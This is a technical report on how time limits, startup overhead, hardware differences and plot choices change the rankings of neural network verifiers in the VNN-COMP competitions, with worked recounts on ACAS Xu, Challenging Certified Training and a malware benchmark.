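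Subtracting one number from every run is accurate only if startup always takes the same time. Brix and colleagues call the measurement flawed and noisy, and they warn that the overhead can make up most of the time on easy instances. Because the organisers subtract the minimum, any startup time beyond it stays in the published figure, so readers cannot tell how much of α,β-CROWN's 0.3 seconds on a counterexample was spent searching for it.

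This problem affected the ranking in 2021. The verifier ERAN, from ETH Zurich, took 3.7 seconds to start without the GPU and 7.1 seconds with it. Subtracting the shorter time from every run left 3.4 seconds of startup in each GPU run, which made ERAN less likely to earn a speed bonus. It scored 581.1 points, just behind the Oxford tool OVAL with 582.0. When the organisers measured the overhead separately for each mode, ERAN scored 643.4 and OVAL 581.8. Bak and colleagues gave both tools third place because the order depended on how they measured overhead and how they judged wrong answers.

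The 2026 times suggest that similar effects remain. Bright uses JAX, a library that compiles code when a program first needs it. On LinearizeNN, ten of Bright's proofs took between 17.9 and 18.1 seconds, although α,β-CROWN needed about half a second for most of the same instances. Times this close together suggest a fixed delay, quite possibly from compilation. Compilation would take less time on a trivial network, which may be why Bright's overhead in the table is only 2.9 seconds.

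A fixed delay may not be startup time, however. NeuralSAT's first 29 proofs on the malware benchmark all took 10.5 or 10.6 seconds. NeuralSAT tries attacks before it attempts a proof, so the delay may be the time it allows for those attacks. If so, it is part of the verification strategy, and subtracting it would be wrong. Distinguishing the two explanations would require the tool to log when each stage begins, because total running times don't include that information.

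The first run in a series can also be slower than the rest. NNV took 15.1 seconds to find a counterexample on the first LSNC-ReLU instance, but only 6.6 to 6.8 seconds on seven similar ones. Vibecheck was also slower on the first instance, at 2.2 seconds against 1.5 to 1.7. The computer may have read files from disk the first time and from memory afterwards. An unrecorded warm-up run before each benchmark would remove most of this effect.

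### A faster machine as a longer limit

Suppose one machine is s times as fast as another, so that a run of Tᵢ seconds on the slower machine takes Tᵢ/s seconds on the faster one. The faster machine solves instance i within the limit t if Tᵢ/s ≤ t, or equivalently Tᵢ ≤ st. If N(t) is the number of instances the slower machine solves within t, then the faster machine solves N(st), so doubling the speed has the same effect on the count as doubling the limit.

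On a machine half as fast, a 20-second limit would give the same LSNC-ReLU counts as a 10-second limit on the published times. α,β-CROWN would solve 12 instances and Vibecheck 57, whereas at full speed both solve all 80 within 20 seconds. A solved count at 20 seconds therefore means little unless the machine is also named.

The rule is only approximate, because a new machine rarely speeds up everything equally. A GPU twice as fast doesn't load libraries any faster, for example. If α,β-CROWN has a limit of 20 seconds and startup takes 5.6 of them, 14.4 seconds remain for verification. The faster GPU can do as much verification in that time as the old one did in 28.8 seconds, so the 20-second limit is equivalent to 34.4 seconds on the old machine rather than 40. An attack that always runs for ten seconds will take just as long on the new machine, and a search that runs out of memory will still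 do so, only sooner.

There may be no single speed ratio between two machines. VNN-COMP's teams could choose a machine with 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, or one with 32 cores and a GPU with 24 GB of memory, and which is faster depends on the tool. In 2026, ten tools used the machine with the GPU and three used the one without.

In the first competition, in 2020, each team used its own hardware, with 4 to 40 processors. For a tool that made perfect use of all of them, that range alone would be equivalent to a tenfold difference in the time limit. Brix and colleagues consider those results not comparable. The change to common machines in 2021 also made it hard to measure progress, because Bak and colleagues could not tell how much of that year's speedup came from better algorithms rather than better hardware.

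### Runs that end near the limit

Running times vary a little even when the same tool runs on the same instance and machine. This hardly matters for a two-second run with a 20-second limit, but a run of 19.9 seconds might time out on the next attempt. With a five-second limit on LSNC-ReLU, Vibecheck misses two counterexamples, with published times of 5.01 and 5.05 seconds. If it had been about 1% faster, it would have solved ten instances instead of eight.

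Small timing differences matter most when many running times are close to the limit. α,β-CROWN's published count of solved instances rises from 12 to 37 between 12.7 and 13.0 seconds. With a limit in that range, the count would depend as much on small fluctuations in speed as on the quality of the verifier. Moving the limit away from the cluster would be better than repeating runs.

The clock's precision also matters. On LinearizeNN, all of CORA's times are close to multiples of 0.205 seconds, probably because a script checks at regular intervals whether the tool has finished, so differences of a tenth of a second are meaningless for such a tool. When the competition still rewarded speed, the organisers sensibly treated times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal and counted anything under one second as one second, as Müller and colleagues describe.

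A practical way to handle runs that finish close to the time limit is to let each run continue for 10% beyond the limit and record when it finishes. Every run that ends within 10% of the limit on either side is then repeated four times, and the instance counts as solved if the median of the five times is within the limit. Narrow successes should be repeated as well as narrow failures, because repeating only the failures would raise the solved count of any tool with many runs near the limit, even if its speed had not changed.

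## How a different limit changes the ranking

The time limit affects a ranking when one tool gets most of its answers early and another gets more of its answers later. Verifiers often differ in this way because they use different methods.

An incomplete verifier runs a short list of steps and then stops, so its solved count N(t) rises quickly and then stays flat, however long the limit. A complete verifier often needs a fixed amount of time before its first proof, for example to compile code or to run an attack that must fail before the proof begins. After that its count keeps rising, though more slowly as the subproblems multiply. If the complete verifier starts behind and later overtakes the incomplete one, their ranking depends on whether the limit falls before or after that point.

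### The condition for a crossover

Suppose tool A leads tool B at a limit t₁. Tool B leads at a longer limit t₂ exactly when

N_B(t₂) − N_B(t₁) > [N_A(t₂) − N_A(t₁)] + [N_A(t₁) − N_B(t₁)].

To overtake A, B must gain more between the two limits than A's gain plus A's original lead. If A is an incomplete tool that has already stopped, its gain is zero, so B only has to gain more than the original lead.

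If verifier A is at least as fast as verifier B on every instance, A solves at least as many instances as B at every time limit. For example, a program that does the same work as another at twice the speed never solves fewer instances. The curves of two verifiers can therefore cross only if each verifier is faster on some instances.

### Why solved counts often grow with the logarithm of the limit

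A simple model shows how slowly a complete verifier's count can rise. Suppose the tool has a fixed cost of o seconds, and the search then takes c seconds, doubled for each further ReLU that it has to split. An instance that needs d splits takes

T = o + c · 2ᵈ

seconds, so the tool solves it within the limit t if d ≤ log₂((t − o)/c). If the instances are spread evenly over the values of d, with k instances for each, then

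N(t) ≈ k · log₂((t − o)/c).

Each doubling of the search time adds k solved instances.

The model also gives the crossover, the time limit at which the complete tool catches up with an incomplete tool whose count has levelled off at P. Setting N(t) = P gives t = o + c · 2^(P/k). With o = 10 seconds, c = 1 second and k = 10, the crossover is at 74 seconds for P = 60 and 138 seconds for P = 70, so ten more easy answers for the incomplete tool nearly double the limit.

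The curves of two complete tools can also cross. Suppose tool A computes loose bounds quickly, with c = 0.1 seconds and work that doubles with each split. Tool B's tighter bounds take ten times as long to compute, but they let it drop enough subproblems that its work grows by a factor of only 1.5 per split. With k = 10 and no fixed overhead, A leads until about 26 seconds, when both have solved 80 instances, and B leads after that.

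Real searches are less regular. A GPU that processes 16,384 subproblems at once can handle 14 levels of splitting in about the time of one, so the doubling starts late. Good splitting choices also reduce the number of levels. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) reports that on one ACAS Xu property, the mean search depth was 9.25 with its own splitting rule and 10.5 with a rival rule. If every split makes two parts, a search with mean depth ℓ ends with at most 2^ℓ parts, which is about 610 for the paper's rule and 1,450 for the rival rule.

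The model's weakest assumption is that instances are spread evenly over d. If hard instances are rarer than easy ones, each doubling of the limit adds fewer answers than the last. Each doubling can also add more. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, correct answers were spread evenly over time, so the count grew roughly in proportion to the limit. With c = 1 second and no fixed overhead, the model would put half of those answers in the first 30 of the 900 seconds. Those results pool many tools, most of which are not built like α,β-CROWN, but they show that logarithmic growth is only a rule of thumb.

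### SuperSimple and NNV on ACAS Xu

The running times that Ladner and colleagues published for ACAS Xu contain a clear crossover between an incomplete and a complete tool. SuperSimple solved 92 of the 186 instances and NNV solved 177. The table gives counterexamples (sat) plus proofs (unsat) at shorter limits:

| Limit t | SuperSimple, sat + unsat | NNV, sat + unsat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 35 + 0 = 35 | 0 |
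| 7 s | 38 + 14 = 52 | 0 |
| 10 s | 38 + 54 = 92 | 47 + 0 = 47 |
| 17.9 s | 38 + 54 = 92 | 47 + 37 = 84 |
| 18.0 s | 38 + 54 = 92 | 47 + 61 = 108 |
| 30 s | 38 + 54 = 92 | 47 + 114 = 161 |
| 116 s | 38 + 54 = 92 | 47 + 130 = 177 |

With a 10-second limit, SuperSimple solves almost twice as many instances as NNV. With the actual limit of 116 seconds, it's the other way round. The crossover is at 18.0 seconds, to within the rounding of the published times.

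SuperSimple runs a fixed list of steps and then stops, so its count would still be 92 with a limit of an hour. It found all its counterexamples within 6.2 seconds. Fourteen of its proofs took about 6.5 seconds, and the other 40 took between 9.5 and 9.8. Plain CROWN probably proved the first 14, and the other 40 probably needed α-CROWN.

NNV has a large fixed overhead even after the organisers' correction for startup. It found 44 of its 47 counterexamples between 7.2 and 7.4 seconds, and its first proof took 17.6 seconds. It then completed 68 proofs within about half a second of each other. NNV's initial sampling of inputs may explain part of the wait.

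If we take NNV's fixed overhead to be 17.5 seconds, its proof count after that follows the logarithmic model surprisingly well at first. NNV had 97 proofs after another 4 seconds, 107 after 8, 119 after 16 and 128 after 32, or roughly ten more per doubling. The next doubling added only one, because NNV had by then proved nearly every property it would prove within the limit.

NNV overtakes SuperSimple on counterexamples at a limit between 7.3 and 7.4 seconds, but on proofs only at 18.0 seconds. With a limit of 10 seconds, NNV is therefore the better choice for finding counterexamples, although SuperSimple's total of proofs and counterexamples is far higher.

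These times exclude startup, which takes 3.6 seconds for SuperSimple and 8.2 seconds for NNV. If a user restarts the tool for every property, the crossover is at about 26 seconds.

At 10 seconds, SuperSimple beats NeuralSAT as well as NNV, although both are highly placed tools. NeuralSAT has at most 42 counterexamples by then and no proofs, because its first proof took 11.1 seconds. It then finds proofs so quickly that it passes SuperSimple before 12 seconds, and it ends with 183 solved instances. A proposer who had set the limit at 10 seconds instead of 12 would have reversed the order of SuperSimple and NeuralSAT.

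### α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck on Challenging Certified Training

The time limit can also change the ranking of the strongest tools. On Kaulen's Challenging Certified Training benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 38 instances and Vibecheck solved 33, but Vibecheck was ahead at short limits.

The recount below covers 52 of the 60 instances, leaving out numbers 31 to 33 and 42 to 46 (counting from zero). α,β-CROWN proved all eight of these and Vibecheck proved six, so the final result on the remaining 52 is 30 to 27.

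| Limit t | α,β-CROWN, sat + unsat | Vibecheck, sat + unsat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 3 + 3 = 6 | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| 30 s | 9 + 10 = 19 | 11 + 5 = 16 |
| 100 s | 11 + 14 = 25 | 11 + 12 = 23 |
| 300 s | 11 + 16 = 27 | 11 + 16 = 27 |
| Full limit | 11 + 19 = 30 | 11 + 16 = 27 |

The time limit varied by instance. The average was 360 seconds, but NeuralSAT returned one proof after 531 seconds. The row for 300 seconds therefore uses 300 seconds or the instance's own limit, whichever is shorter.

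Vibecheck's early lead comes mostly from counterexamples. It found all 11 of its counterexamples within 8.4 seconds, while α,β-CROWN needed up to 56 seconds to find its 11. α,β-CROWN was quicker with proofs of medium difficulty and had completed twice as many proofs as Vibecheck by 30 seconds. A benchmark with more violated properties would have favoured Vibecheck for longer.

On these 52 instances, α,β-CROWN took the lead at 20 seconds. Vibecheck then finished three proofs between 235 and 246 seconds, which put it one instance ahead. α,β-CROWN drew level at 298 seconds and led again from 481. With a limit of 250 seconds, Vibecheck would therefore have won by a single instance, whereas α,β-CROWN would have won with a limit of 200 or 500.

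The eight omitted instances could change some of this. On all 60 instances, Vibecheck has 13 answers at five seconds, and α,β-CROWN could lead only if it had proved all eight within that time. That is hardly plausible, since Vibecheck failed on two of them and took at least 30 seconds on five others. At 30 seconds Vibecheck has only 17 answers, so α,β-CROWN leads regardless of its times on the eight. α,β-CROWN therefore does overtake Vibecheck between five and 30 seconds. Vibecheck's second lead is much less certain, because it disappears if α,β-CROWN had proved six of the eight by 246 seconds.

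The benchmark also has an example of a better attack succeeding where extra time did not. The instances come in groups of ten, one for each network. Judging by α,β-CROWN's times, each group appears to run from the easiest instances to those on which Kaulen's earlier runs had timed out after 1,000 seconds. If so, Vibecheck found counterexamples for three of the 18 instances that had timed out, in 2.4, 4.2 and 8.3 seconds. The earlier runs had presumably spent most of their 1,000 seconds on each of these three looking for a proof that does not exist. In the competition, α,β-CROWN also found two of the three counterexamples, within 29 seconds.

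### When a recount is valid

All these counts at shorter limits rest on the assumption that a tool with a 10-second limit would do exactly what it did in the first 10 seconds of a longer run. This is true of a tool that ignores the limit, but VNN-COMP's tools receive the limit in advance and may adjust their strategy to it.

A tool might spend up to a tenth of the time limit on its attack and then need five seconds for a proof. With a limit of 300 seconds, the attack lasts 30 seconds and the proof is finished after 35. If the results of that run were recounted with a cutoff of 20 seconds, the instance would count as unsolved. In a real run with a limit of 20 seconds, the attack would last two seconds and the proof would be finished after seven.

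A recount can also overestimate how many instances a tool would solve under a shorter limit. If the same tool finds a counterexample 15 seconds into its 30-second attack, the recount at 20 seconds includes it. With an actual 20-second limit, the tool would have stopped the attack after two seconds and might never have found it.

The recount gives NeuralSAT no proofs on ACAS Xu at 10 seconds, but this may be too low. The delay before NeuralSAT's first proof may come from a time allowance for attacks. If a shorter limit reduces that allowance, NeuralSAT could prove many of these properties within 10 seconds. If the allowance is fixed, the recount is right. The published times are consistent with both explanations.

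Tuning is another problem, even for tools that ignore the limit while running. Kaulen and colleagues explain that in 2025 the teams chose their tools' parameters before the organisers published the final test sets. The teams could still choose settings to suit the usual limits. The NNV team adapts its approach to each benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate competition version and asks people to use the main version for anything except reproducing the results.

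Without a speed bonus, a team with a 100-second limit has little reason to prefer an answer after 5 seconds to one after 50. If the limit were 10 seconds, the same team would probably shorten the attack or skip a slow preparatory step. Recounts at short limits therefore probably underestimate what the tools could do if tuned for those limits. The crossover at 18 seconds between SuperSimple and NNV comes from the versions their developers submitted for a limit of 116 seconds. NNV might well have caught up earlier if its team had prepared for a limit of 20 seconds.

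I would trust a recount at half the original time limit much more than one at a tenth of it, because a team would have less reason to change its settings for the shorter limit.

The best way to check the recount is to run the tools again with the shorter limit. Repeating ACAS Xu with a limit of 20 seconds takes at most 62 minutes per tool, plus startup. If the new count matches the recount, the tool's behaviour probably doesn't depend much on the limit. If it is higher, the difference shows how far the recount was too low. Developers would still need a chance to retune their tools before anyone could say which is best at 20 seconds.

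No published study appears to have run the same neural network verifiers separately under two or more time limits and compared the rankings. König's work comes close by dividing an hour between two tools, but it did so to test combinations of tools. Comparing different years of VNN-COMP does not help much, because the tools and often the benchmarks changed along with the limits.

### Limits longer than the original

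A recount cannot go past the original limit, but it does bound a tool's count at longer limits. If the tool solved N(L) instances within the original limit L and r of its runs were still going at that point, it would solve between N(L) and N(L) + r instances at any longer limit, provided that it behaved the same way under that limit. The published times do not show which runs timed out, so r can be as large as the number of unsolved instances.

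For NNV on ACAS Xu, the bounds are 177 and 186. SuperSimple has finished with 92, so it can't catch up. On Challenging Certified Training, the bounds are 38 and 60 for α,β-CROWN, and 33 and 60 for Vibecheck. A longer limit could therefore produce yet another order.

Runs that time out also distort averages. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* used a limit of three hours per network and gave no average search depth where runs had timed out, because those searches were still growing. For one property, it averaged only over the networks on which both splitting rules finished. This comparison is fair for those networks but leaves out the hardest ones, where a better splitting rule might matter most.

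### Rankings that hold at every limit

The cactus-plot curves of many pairs of tools never cross. On ACAS Xu, PyRAT was faster than NNV on every instance that NNV solved. PyRAT needed at most 5.8 seconds to find a counterexample, while NNV needed at least 7.2. For the properties that both tools proved, PyRAT took at most 2.8 seconds and NNV at least 17.6. PyRAT also starts slightly faster, so including startup time does not change the order. Because PyRAT solved all 186 instances, a longer limit could at best let NNV solve as many.

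A tool can lead at every time limit without being faster on every instance. On Challenging Certified Training, Vibecheck solved more instances than PyRAT at every limit from one second upwards and finished with 33 against 16. PyRAT found one counterexample that Vibecheck missed and was a tenth of a second faster on another, but Vibecheck's lead was too large for these instances to change the ranking.

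Other crossovers come too early to matter in practice. On ACAS Xu, SuperSimple has eight answers at a limit of 0.25 seconds and α,β-CROWN has none, but by 0.4 seconds α,β-CROWN has more than 40 and SuperSimple has 11. Both limits are shorter than the several seconds each tool takes to start.

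## Drawing cactus and survival plots

A recount at a few time limits can miss a crossover between two of them. A plot shows the solved count at every limit up to the original one, and drawing it requires only a list of running times. The same list can be plotted in several ways that look very different.

### From running times to a curve

The following table adds a tool C to the invented comparison of tools A and B, again with a limit of 300 seconds.

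| Instance | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 s | 6 s | 2.5 s |
| 2 | 1 s | 7 s | 2.2 s |
| 3 | 2 s | 9 s | 4.2 s |
| 4 | 8 s | 30 s | 40 s |
| 5 | unknown after 12 s | 80 s | wrong answer after 1 s |
| 6 | stopped at 300 s | 200 s | stopped at 300 s |

To draw a cactus plot, do the following for each tool:

1. Drop every run that did not end in a correct answer.
2. Sort the remaining times from shortest to longest.
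3. Plot the i-th smallest time against i, with i on the horizontal axis.

Tool C loses instances 5 and 6 in the first step, which leaves the sorted times 2.2, 2.5, 4.2 and 40 seconds. The three curves have these points:

| Number solved, i | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 s | 6 s | 2.2 s |
| 2 | 1 s | 7 s | 2.5 s |
| 3 | 2 s | 9 s | 4.2 s |
| 4 | 8 s | 30 s | 40 s |
| 5 | – | 80 s | – |
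| 6 | – | 200 s | – |

The points in one row can come from different instances. For example, Tool C's first point comes from instance 2, while the other tools' first points come from instance 1.

In a cactus plot, the solved count N(t) is the number of a tool's points on or below a horizontal line at height t. At 35 seconds, the count is four for tools A and B and three for tool C. The i-th smallest time is the shortest limit at which N(t) reaches i, so swapping the axes turns the cactus plot into a plot of N(t) against t, known as a cumulative plot.

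A survival plot shows the share of instances that a tool has not yet solved at time t. With n instances, this share is

S(t) = 1 − N(t)/n.

At 10 seconds, S(t) is 1 − 4/6, or 33%, for tool A and 50% for the other two. The total n must include the runs dropped in the first step. If n excluded tool C's wrong answer, C's final share of unsolved instances would fall from 33% to 20%, so the wrong answer would improve C's curve.

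| Plot | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | A better tool's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cactus | Number solved, i | i-th smallest time | is lower and extends further right |
| Cumulative | Time t | N(t) or N(t)/n | is higher |
| Survival | Time t | 1 − N(t)/n | is lower |

N(t) changes in steps, so the curves should be drawn as steps. Tool B solves its fourth instance at 30 seconds and its fifth at 80, so a sloping line would show four and a half solved instances at 55 seconds. With hundreds of instances, the difference between stepped and sloping lines is too small to see.

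A cactus plot can also hide a crossover. Tool B overtakes tool A at 80 seconds, which is obvious on a cumulative plot because A's curve is flat at four by then and B's rises past it. On the cactus plot, A's curve stays below B's for all four of its points and then ends, so the curves never meet. Similarly, on ACAS Xu, SuperSimple's curve stays below NNV's up to its 92nd and last instance, and nothing marks the crossover at 18 seconds. Drawing a vertical line from each curve's last point up to the time limit makes the crossover visible, because the other tool's curve has to cross that line.

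### Plots of verifier running times since 2017

Authors use the names of these plots inconsistently, so the axis labels are a better guide than the caption. In an early example, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), Rudy Bunel and colleagues compared new branch-and-bound methods with older tools, allowing two hours per property. Their plots show the share of properties solved within each time budget, so higher curves are better. The paper's appendix calls these cactus plots, but in this report they are cumulative plots.

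Reluplex, the best of the older tools, solved 149 of 188 ACAS Xu properties (79.26%) in two hours. BaBSB, one of the new methods, solved 185 (98.40%) in one hour. Bunel and colleagues also report that BaBSB matched Reluplex's final share in about a hundredth of the time. On a cumulative plot, that factor is the horizontal distance between the two curves at a height of 79%.

For 20 of these properties, they also plotted the number solved against the number of subproblems explored. Such a plot does not depend on the speed of the machine, but it does not show how much work each subproblem takes. BaBSB needed 1.81 seconds per subproblem on average, while an older tool called Planet needed 0.0015 seconds. Counting subproblems instead of time therefore favours BaBSB over Planet by a factor of about 1,200, so the plot is a fair comparison only alongside the average times, which the paper gives.

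An extended version of the study, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), has cactus plots with a clear crossover. It compared BaBSR, which uses a quick estimate to choose which ReLUs to split on, with MIPplanet, which passes the problem to a general optimisation solver. On 1,200 properties of a small MNIST network, with a one-hour limit, BaBSR was well ahead on the easy properties, but MIPplanet was slightly ahead on the hardest ones. On a larger network, BaBSR led throughout.

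The paper's tentative explanation is that BaBSR's estimates become unreliable after many splits. On the larger network, each step takes so much longer that BaBSR makes at most a tenth as many splits in an hour, so its estimates may not become unreliable before time runs out. If so, a longer time limit could have produced a crossover there too.

Those plots show only three tools because the researchers first tested the candidates, with a limit of 100 seconds, on properties that MIPplanet could solve in that time. They excluded four tools that solved none of the properties and a fifth that did much worse than MIPplanet. This saved a lot of computing, but it could also have excluded a tool that starts slowly and does well later, a pattern that cactus plots are supposed to reveal.

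VNN-COMP's reports have included a cactus plot for each benchmark since at least 2022. Ladner and colleagues do the same for 2026 and add two plots that pool instances from many benchmarks. Anyone can use the published running times to redraw the plots with different axes.

### Choosing the axes

A linear time axis gives most of its length to long runs. On ACAS Xu, with a linear axis from 0 to 116 seconds, the part before the SuperSimple and NNV curves cross takes up 16% of the axis. With a logarithmic axis from 0.1 to 116 seconds, it takes up 74%. A logarithmic axis is usually better for verifiers because most of them solve many instances in the first few seconds.

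A logarithmic time axis makes two patterns easy to recognise. If one tool takes exactly twice as long as another on every instance, their curves have the same shape and are a fixed distance apart along that axis. If each doubling of the time limit adds the same number of answers, the curve is a straight line.

A logarithmic axis exaggerates differences between very short times. The distance from 0.01 to 0.1 seconds is the same as from 10 to 100 seconds, although VNN-COMP's correction for startup time is far too rough for hundredths of a second to be meaningful. A logarithmic axis also cannot show a time of zero. One remedy is to make the axis linear up to one second and logarithmic after that.

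Cactus plots often omit the left part of the solved axis, where every tool is fast, to leave more room for the hard instances. This makes the differences between tools look larger. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark in 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 160 instances and Bright solved 122. If the axis started at 110, Bright's curve would be about a quarter as long as α,β-CROWN's, although it solved about three quarters as many instances.

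Cutting the axis can also remove a tool from the plot. On ACAS Xu, an axis starting at 100 would leave out SuperSimple, which solved 92 instances, and readers would not see that it beats NNV at short time limits. A cut axis is acceptable if the caption mentions it and a table gives the counts at short limits.

Percentages make benchmarks of different sizes comparable, but they hide the number of instances behind each curve. One instance accounts for 8.3 percentage points on cersyve, a 12-instance benchmark on safety certificates for controllers, and 0.09 points on safeNLP. The caption should therefore give the number of instances and say whether it includes those that a tool does not support, because leaving them out raises that tool's curve.

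### Separate curves for sat and unsat

Finding a counterexample and proving a property are different tasks, and one curve for both can hide a complete failure at one of them. Bunel and colleagues drew separate curves for ACAS Xu, which showed that Planet had solved no sat instances. On the combined plot, Planet just looks like a weak tool. It had no quick search for counterexamples and could return one only after fixing the sign of every ReLU.

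SV-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers of ordinary software, makes a similar distinction in its rankings. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes one ranking that counts only points for reported violations and a new one that counts only points for proofs. The verifier Symbiotic won the ranking for violations and came third overall, but it was not among the top three for proofs (SV-COMP, 2026).

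Separate curves for sat and unsat instances are easier to plot as counts than as percentages, because percentages require the total number of each, and it may not be known whether an unsolved instance is sat or unsat. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN finds 33 of the 200 instances sat and 127 unsat, and only another tool could classify the remaining 40.

### The virtual best solver

Many plots include a curve for the virtual best solver, a hypothetical tool that matches the fastest real tool on each instance. In the example with tools A, B and C, its times are 0.5, 1, 2, 8, 80 and 200 seconds. It follows tool A's curve for four instances and tool B's for the last two. Wrong answers have to be dropped before taking the minimum, or tool C's wrong answer on instance 5 would give the virtual best solver a time of one second instead of 80.

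If the tools solve different instances, the virtual best solver does better than any of them. On Challenging Certified Training, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each found 11 counterexamples, but Vibecheck found one that α,β-CROWN missed, so together they found at least 12. The gap between the virtual best solver and the best real tool is how much one could gain by choosing the right tool for each instance.

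However, no one can run the virtual best solver. Running all the tools in parallel comes close, but with 13 tools it needs 13 machines. The virtual best solver's curve also depends on which tools are in the comparison, and adding a tool can improve the curve but never worsen it.

### When instances have different limits

Time limits often vary among the instances in a pooled plot, which makes a single time axis misleading. Suppose ten instances have a limit of 20 seconds and another ten have a limit of 200. Tool D needs 15 seconds for each instance in the first group and 150 for each in the second. Tool E needs 25 seconds for every instance, so it solves only the ten in the second group.

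With a limit of 100 seconds, tool E would solve all 20 instances and tool D only ten. A pooled plot shows ten solved instances for each tool at 100 seconds, because it counts E's runs on the first group as failures, although they ended after 20 seconds.

A curve pooled across VNN-COMP's benchmarks also flattens partly because of the time limits, even if the tools would have kept solving instances with more time. In 2026, nearly a third of the regular track's 3,373 instances came from safeNLP, which had a limit of 20 seconds. After 20 seconds, plus a small allowance for startup, no tool can gain another safeNLP answer.

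A better choice is to divide each running time by the instance's own limit. If instance i has running time Tᵢ and limit Lᵢ, the plot shows how many instances have Tᵢ/Lᵢ ≤ u, for u from 0 to 1. The value at u = 1 is the official solved count, and the value at u = 0.5 is the count with every limit halved. Tool D's answers all come at u = 0.75 and tool E's all come at u = 0.125, so the plot correctly shows that with halved limits D solves nothing and E still solves ten.

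The drawback is that u no longer corresponds to a fixed number of seconds. At u = 0.1, a safeNLP run has had two seconds, while a run with a one-hour limit has had six minutes. A reader who wants to know what a tool can do in a given number of seconds needs a separate plot for each limit, or a pooled plot in seconds that stops at the shortest limit.

Another solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate from survival analysis. Each time a tool solves one or more instances, the estimate multiplies the share of unsolved instances by 1 − d/r, where d is the number solved at that time and r is the number of runs still going just before it. For tool E, ten runs are still going at 25 seconds and all of them succeed then, so the estimated share falls from 1 to 0. This correctly implies that E would have solved all 20 instances by that time.

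This method works only if the time limits are unrelated to difficulty. In the Relusplitter benchmark, the rewritten networks are harder and have longer time limits, so the runs that continue longest are not typical of the rest.

Pooling also gives large benchmarks more weight. In the regular track, Bright solved 2,048 instances and NNV 1,991, so Bright's pooled curve extends further right. NNV still ranked higher, because the competition gives every benchmark equal weight.

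### Performance profiles

Elizabeth Dolan and Jorge Moré proposed performance profiles in 2002 for comparing optimisation software. A profile compares each running time with the fastest one on the same instance. If T(i, s) is the time of tool s on instance i, the ratio is

r(i, s) = T(i, s) / (shortest time of any tool on instance i),

and it counts as infinite if the tool did not solve the instance. The profile is the share of instances on which the ratio is at most τ:

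ρₛ(τ) = (number of instances with r(i, s) ≤ τ) / n.

At τ = 1, this is the share of instances on which the tool was fastest. For very large τ, it is the share that the tool solved.

Nicholas Gould and Jennifer Scott objected in 2016 that the order of the tools behind the leader can depend on which tools are in the comparison. Tools A, B and C show how this happens. At τ = 2, the profiles are:

| | With tool A | Without tool A |
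|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 4/6 | – |
| Tool B | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| Tool C | 0/6 | 4/6 |

B is ahead of C when tool A is included, but removing A puts C ahead of B, although neither tool's running times have changed. On the first three instances, A is more than twice as fast as C, and C is more than twice as fast as B. With A included, neither B nor C is within a factor of two of the best time on these instances. Without A, C has the best time and only B is outside that factor.

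A profile is therefore good for comparing each tool with the leader but unreliable for ranking the other tools, unless each pair gets its own profile. Cactus plots do not have this problem because each tool's curve depends only on its own times.

Very short running times also make ratios between verifiers misleading. NeuralSAT found a counterexample on ACAS Xu in 0.01 seconds. A tool that took 0.3 seconds would have a ratio of 30, the same as a tool that took 300 seconds when NeuralSAT took 10. VNN-COMP's old rule of counting any time under one second as one second would prevent this.

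### Score-based quantile plots

Cactus plots, survival plots and performance profiles all treat a wrong answer as an unsolved instance, so tool C's wrong answer has the same effect as tool A's "unknown". SV-COMP uses score-based quantile plots, which include penalties for wrong answers. These are cactus plots with the accumulated score on the horizontal axis instead of the number of instances solved. A tool's curve starts at the sum of its penalties, and each correct answer, from fastest to slowest, extends it to the right by the points earned. The curve ends at the tool's total score.

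Under VNN-COMP's scoring, tool C would start at −150 and end at −110 after four correct answers. Tool A would start at zero and end at 40, although it solved the same number of instances.

SV-COMP awards two points for a correct proof and one for a correctly reported violation, and it deducts 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof. In one 2026 category with 6,789 programs, all of them correct, the analysis tool Infer scored −104,028, which requires at least 6,502 false alarms. All the positive scores would fit into less than an eighth of the width of an axis long enough to include Infer. In practice the axis has to be cut off on the left, and the caption should name any tool that is left out as a result.

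Such a plot would also change how verifiers compare in VNN-COMP. In the regular track, NeuralSAT solved 2,637 instances and Bright 2,048, so NeuralSAT's curve extends much further right on an ordinary cactus plot. But Ladner and colleagues also list 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, including missing counterexamples, and at most one for Bright. With a penalty of 150 points for each incorrect result, NeuralSAT's score-based curve would end at 12,270 and Bright's at 20,330 or more. NeuralSAT still finished three places above Bright because the organisers score each benchmark separately and never below zero, so penalties on one benchmark cannot reduce the points from another.

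## What tables and plots each show and hide

Bright, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple are quite different verifiers, but they tied on MalBeWare, the malware benchmark of VNN-COMP 2026. Each proved 120 properties and found 29 counterexamples on the benchmark's 150 instances, with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. Their rows are therefore identical in the results table that Ladner and colleagues published. The table still has a column for the number of instances on which each tool was fastest, but the column contains only zeros because speed no longer earns points.

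### A three-way tie on the malware benchmark

The published running times separate the three tools easily:

| Limit t | Bright | NeuralSAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 s | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| 5 s | 61 | 29 | 29 |
| 15 s | 149 | 149 | 29 |
| 25 s | 149 | 149 | 147 |
| 100 s | 149 | 149 | 149 |

SuperSimple finds all its counterexamples in about a second, before the other two tools have returned any answer. Bright overtakes it just before two seconds and leads until NeuralSAT catches up at 12.2 seconds. SuperSimple's first proof takes 18.5 seconds, and it needs 37 seconds to match the other two.

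An incomplete tool is not necessarily fast, even though it skips the exhaustive search. SuperSimple finished within ten seconds on ACAS Xu, but here it is the slowest of the three tools at proofs. Its 120 proofs took about 41 minutes in total, compared with 22 minutes for NeuralSAT and 12 for Bright. Hardware probably explains much of the difference, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU and these networks have up to 1.5 million parameters, compared with 13,000 for ACAS Xu.

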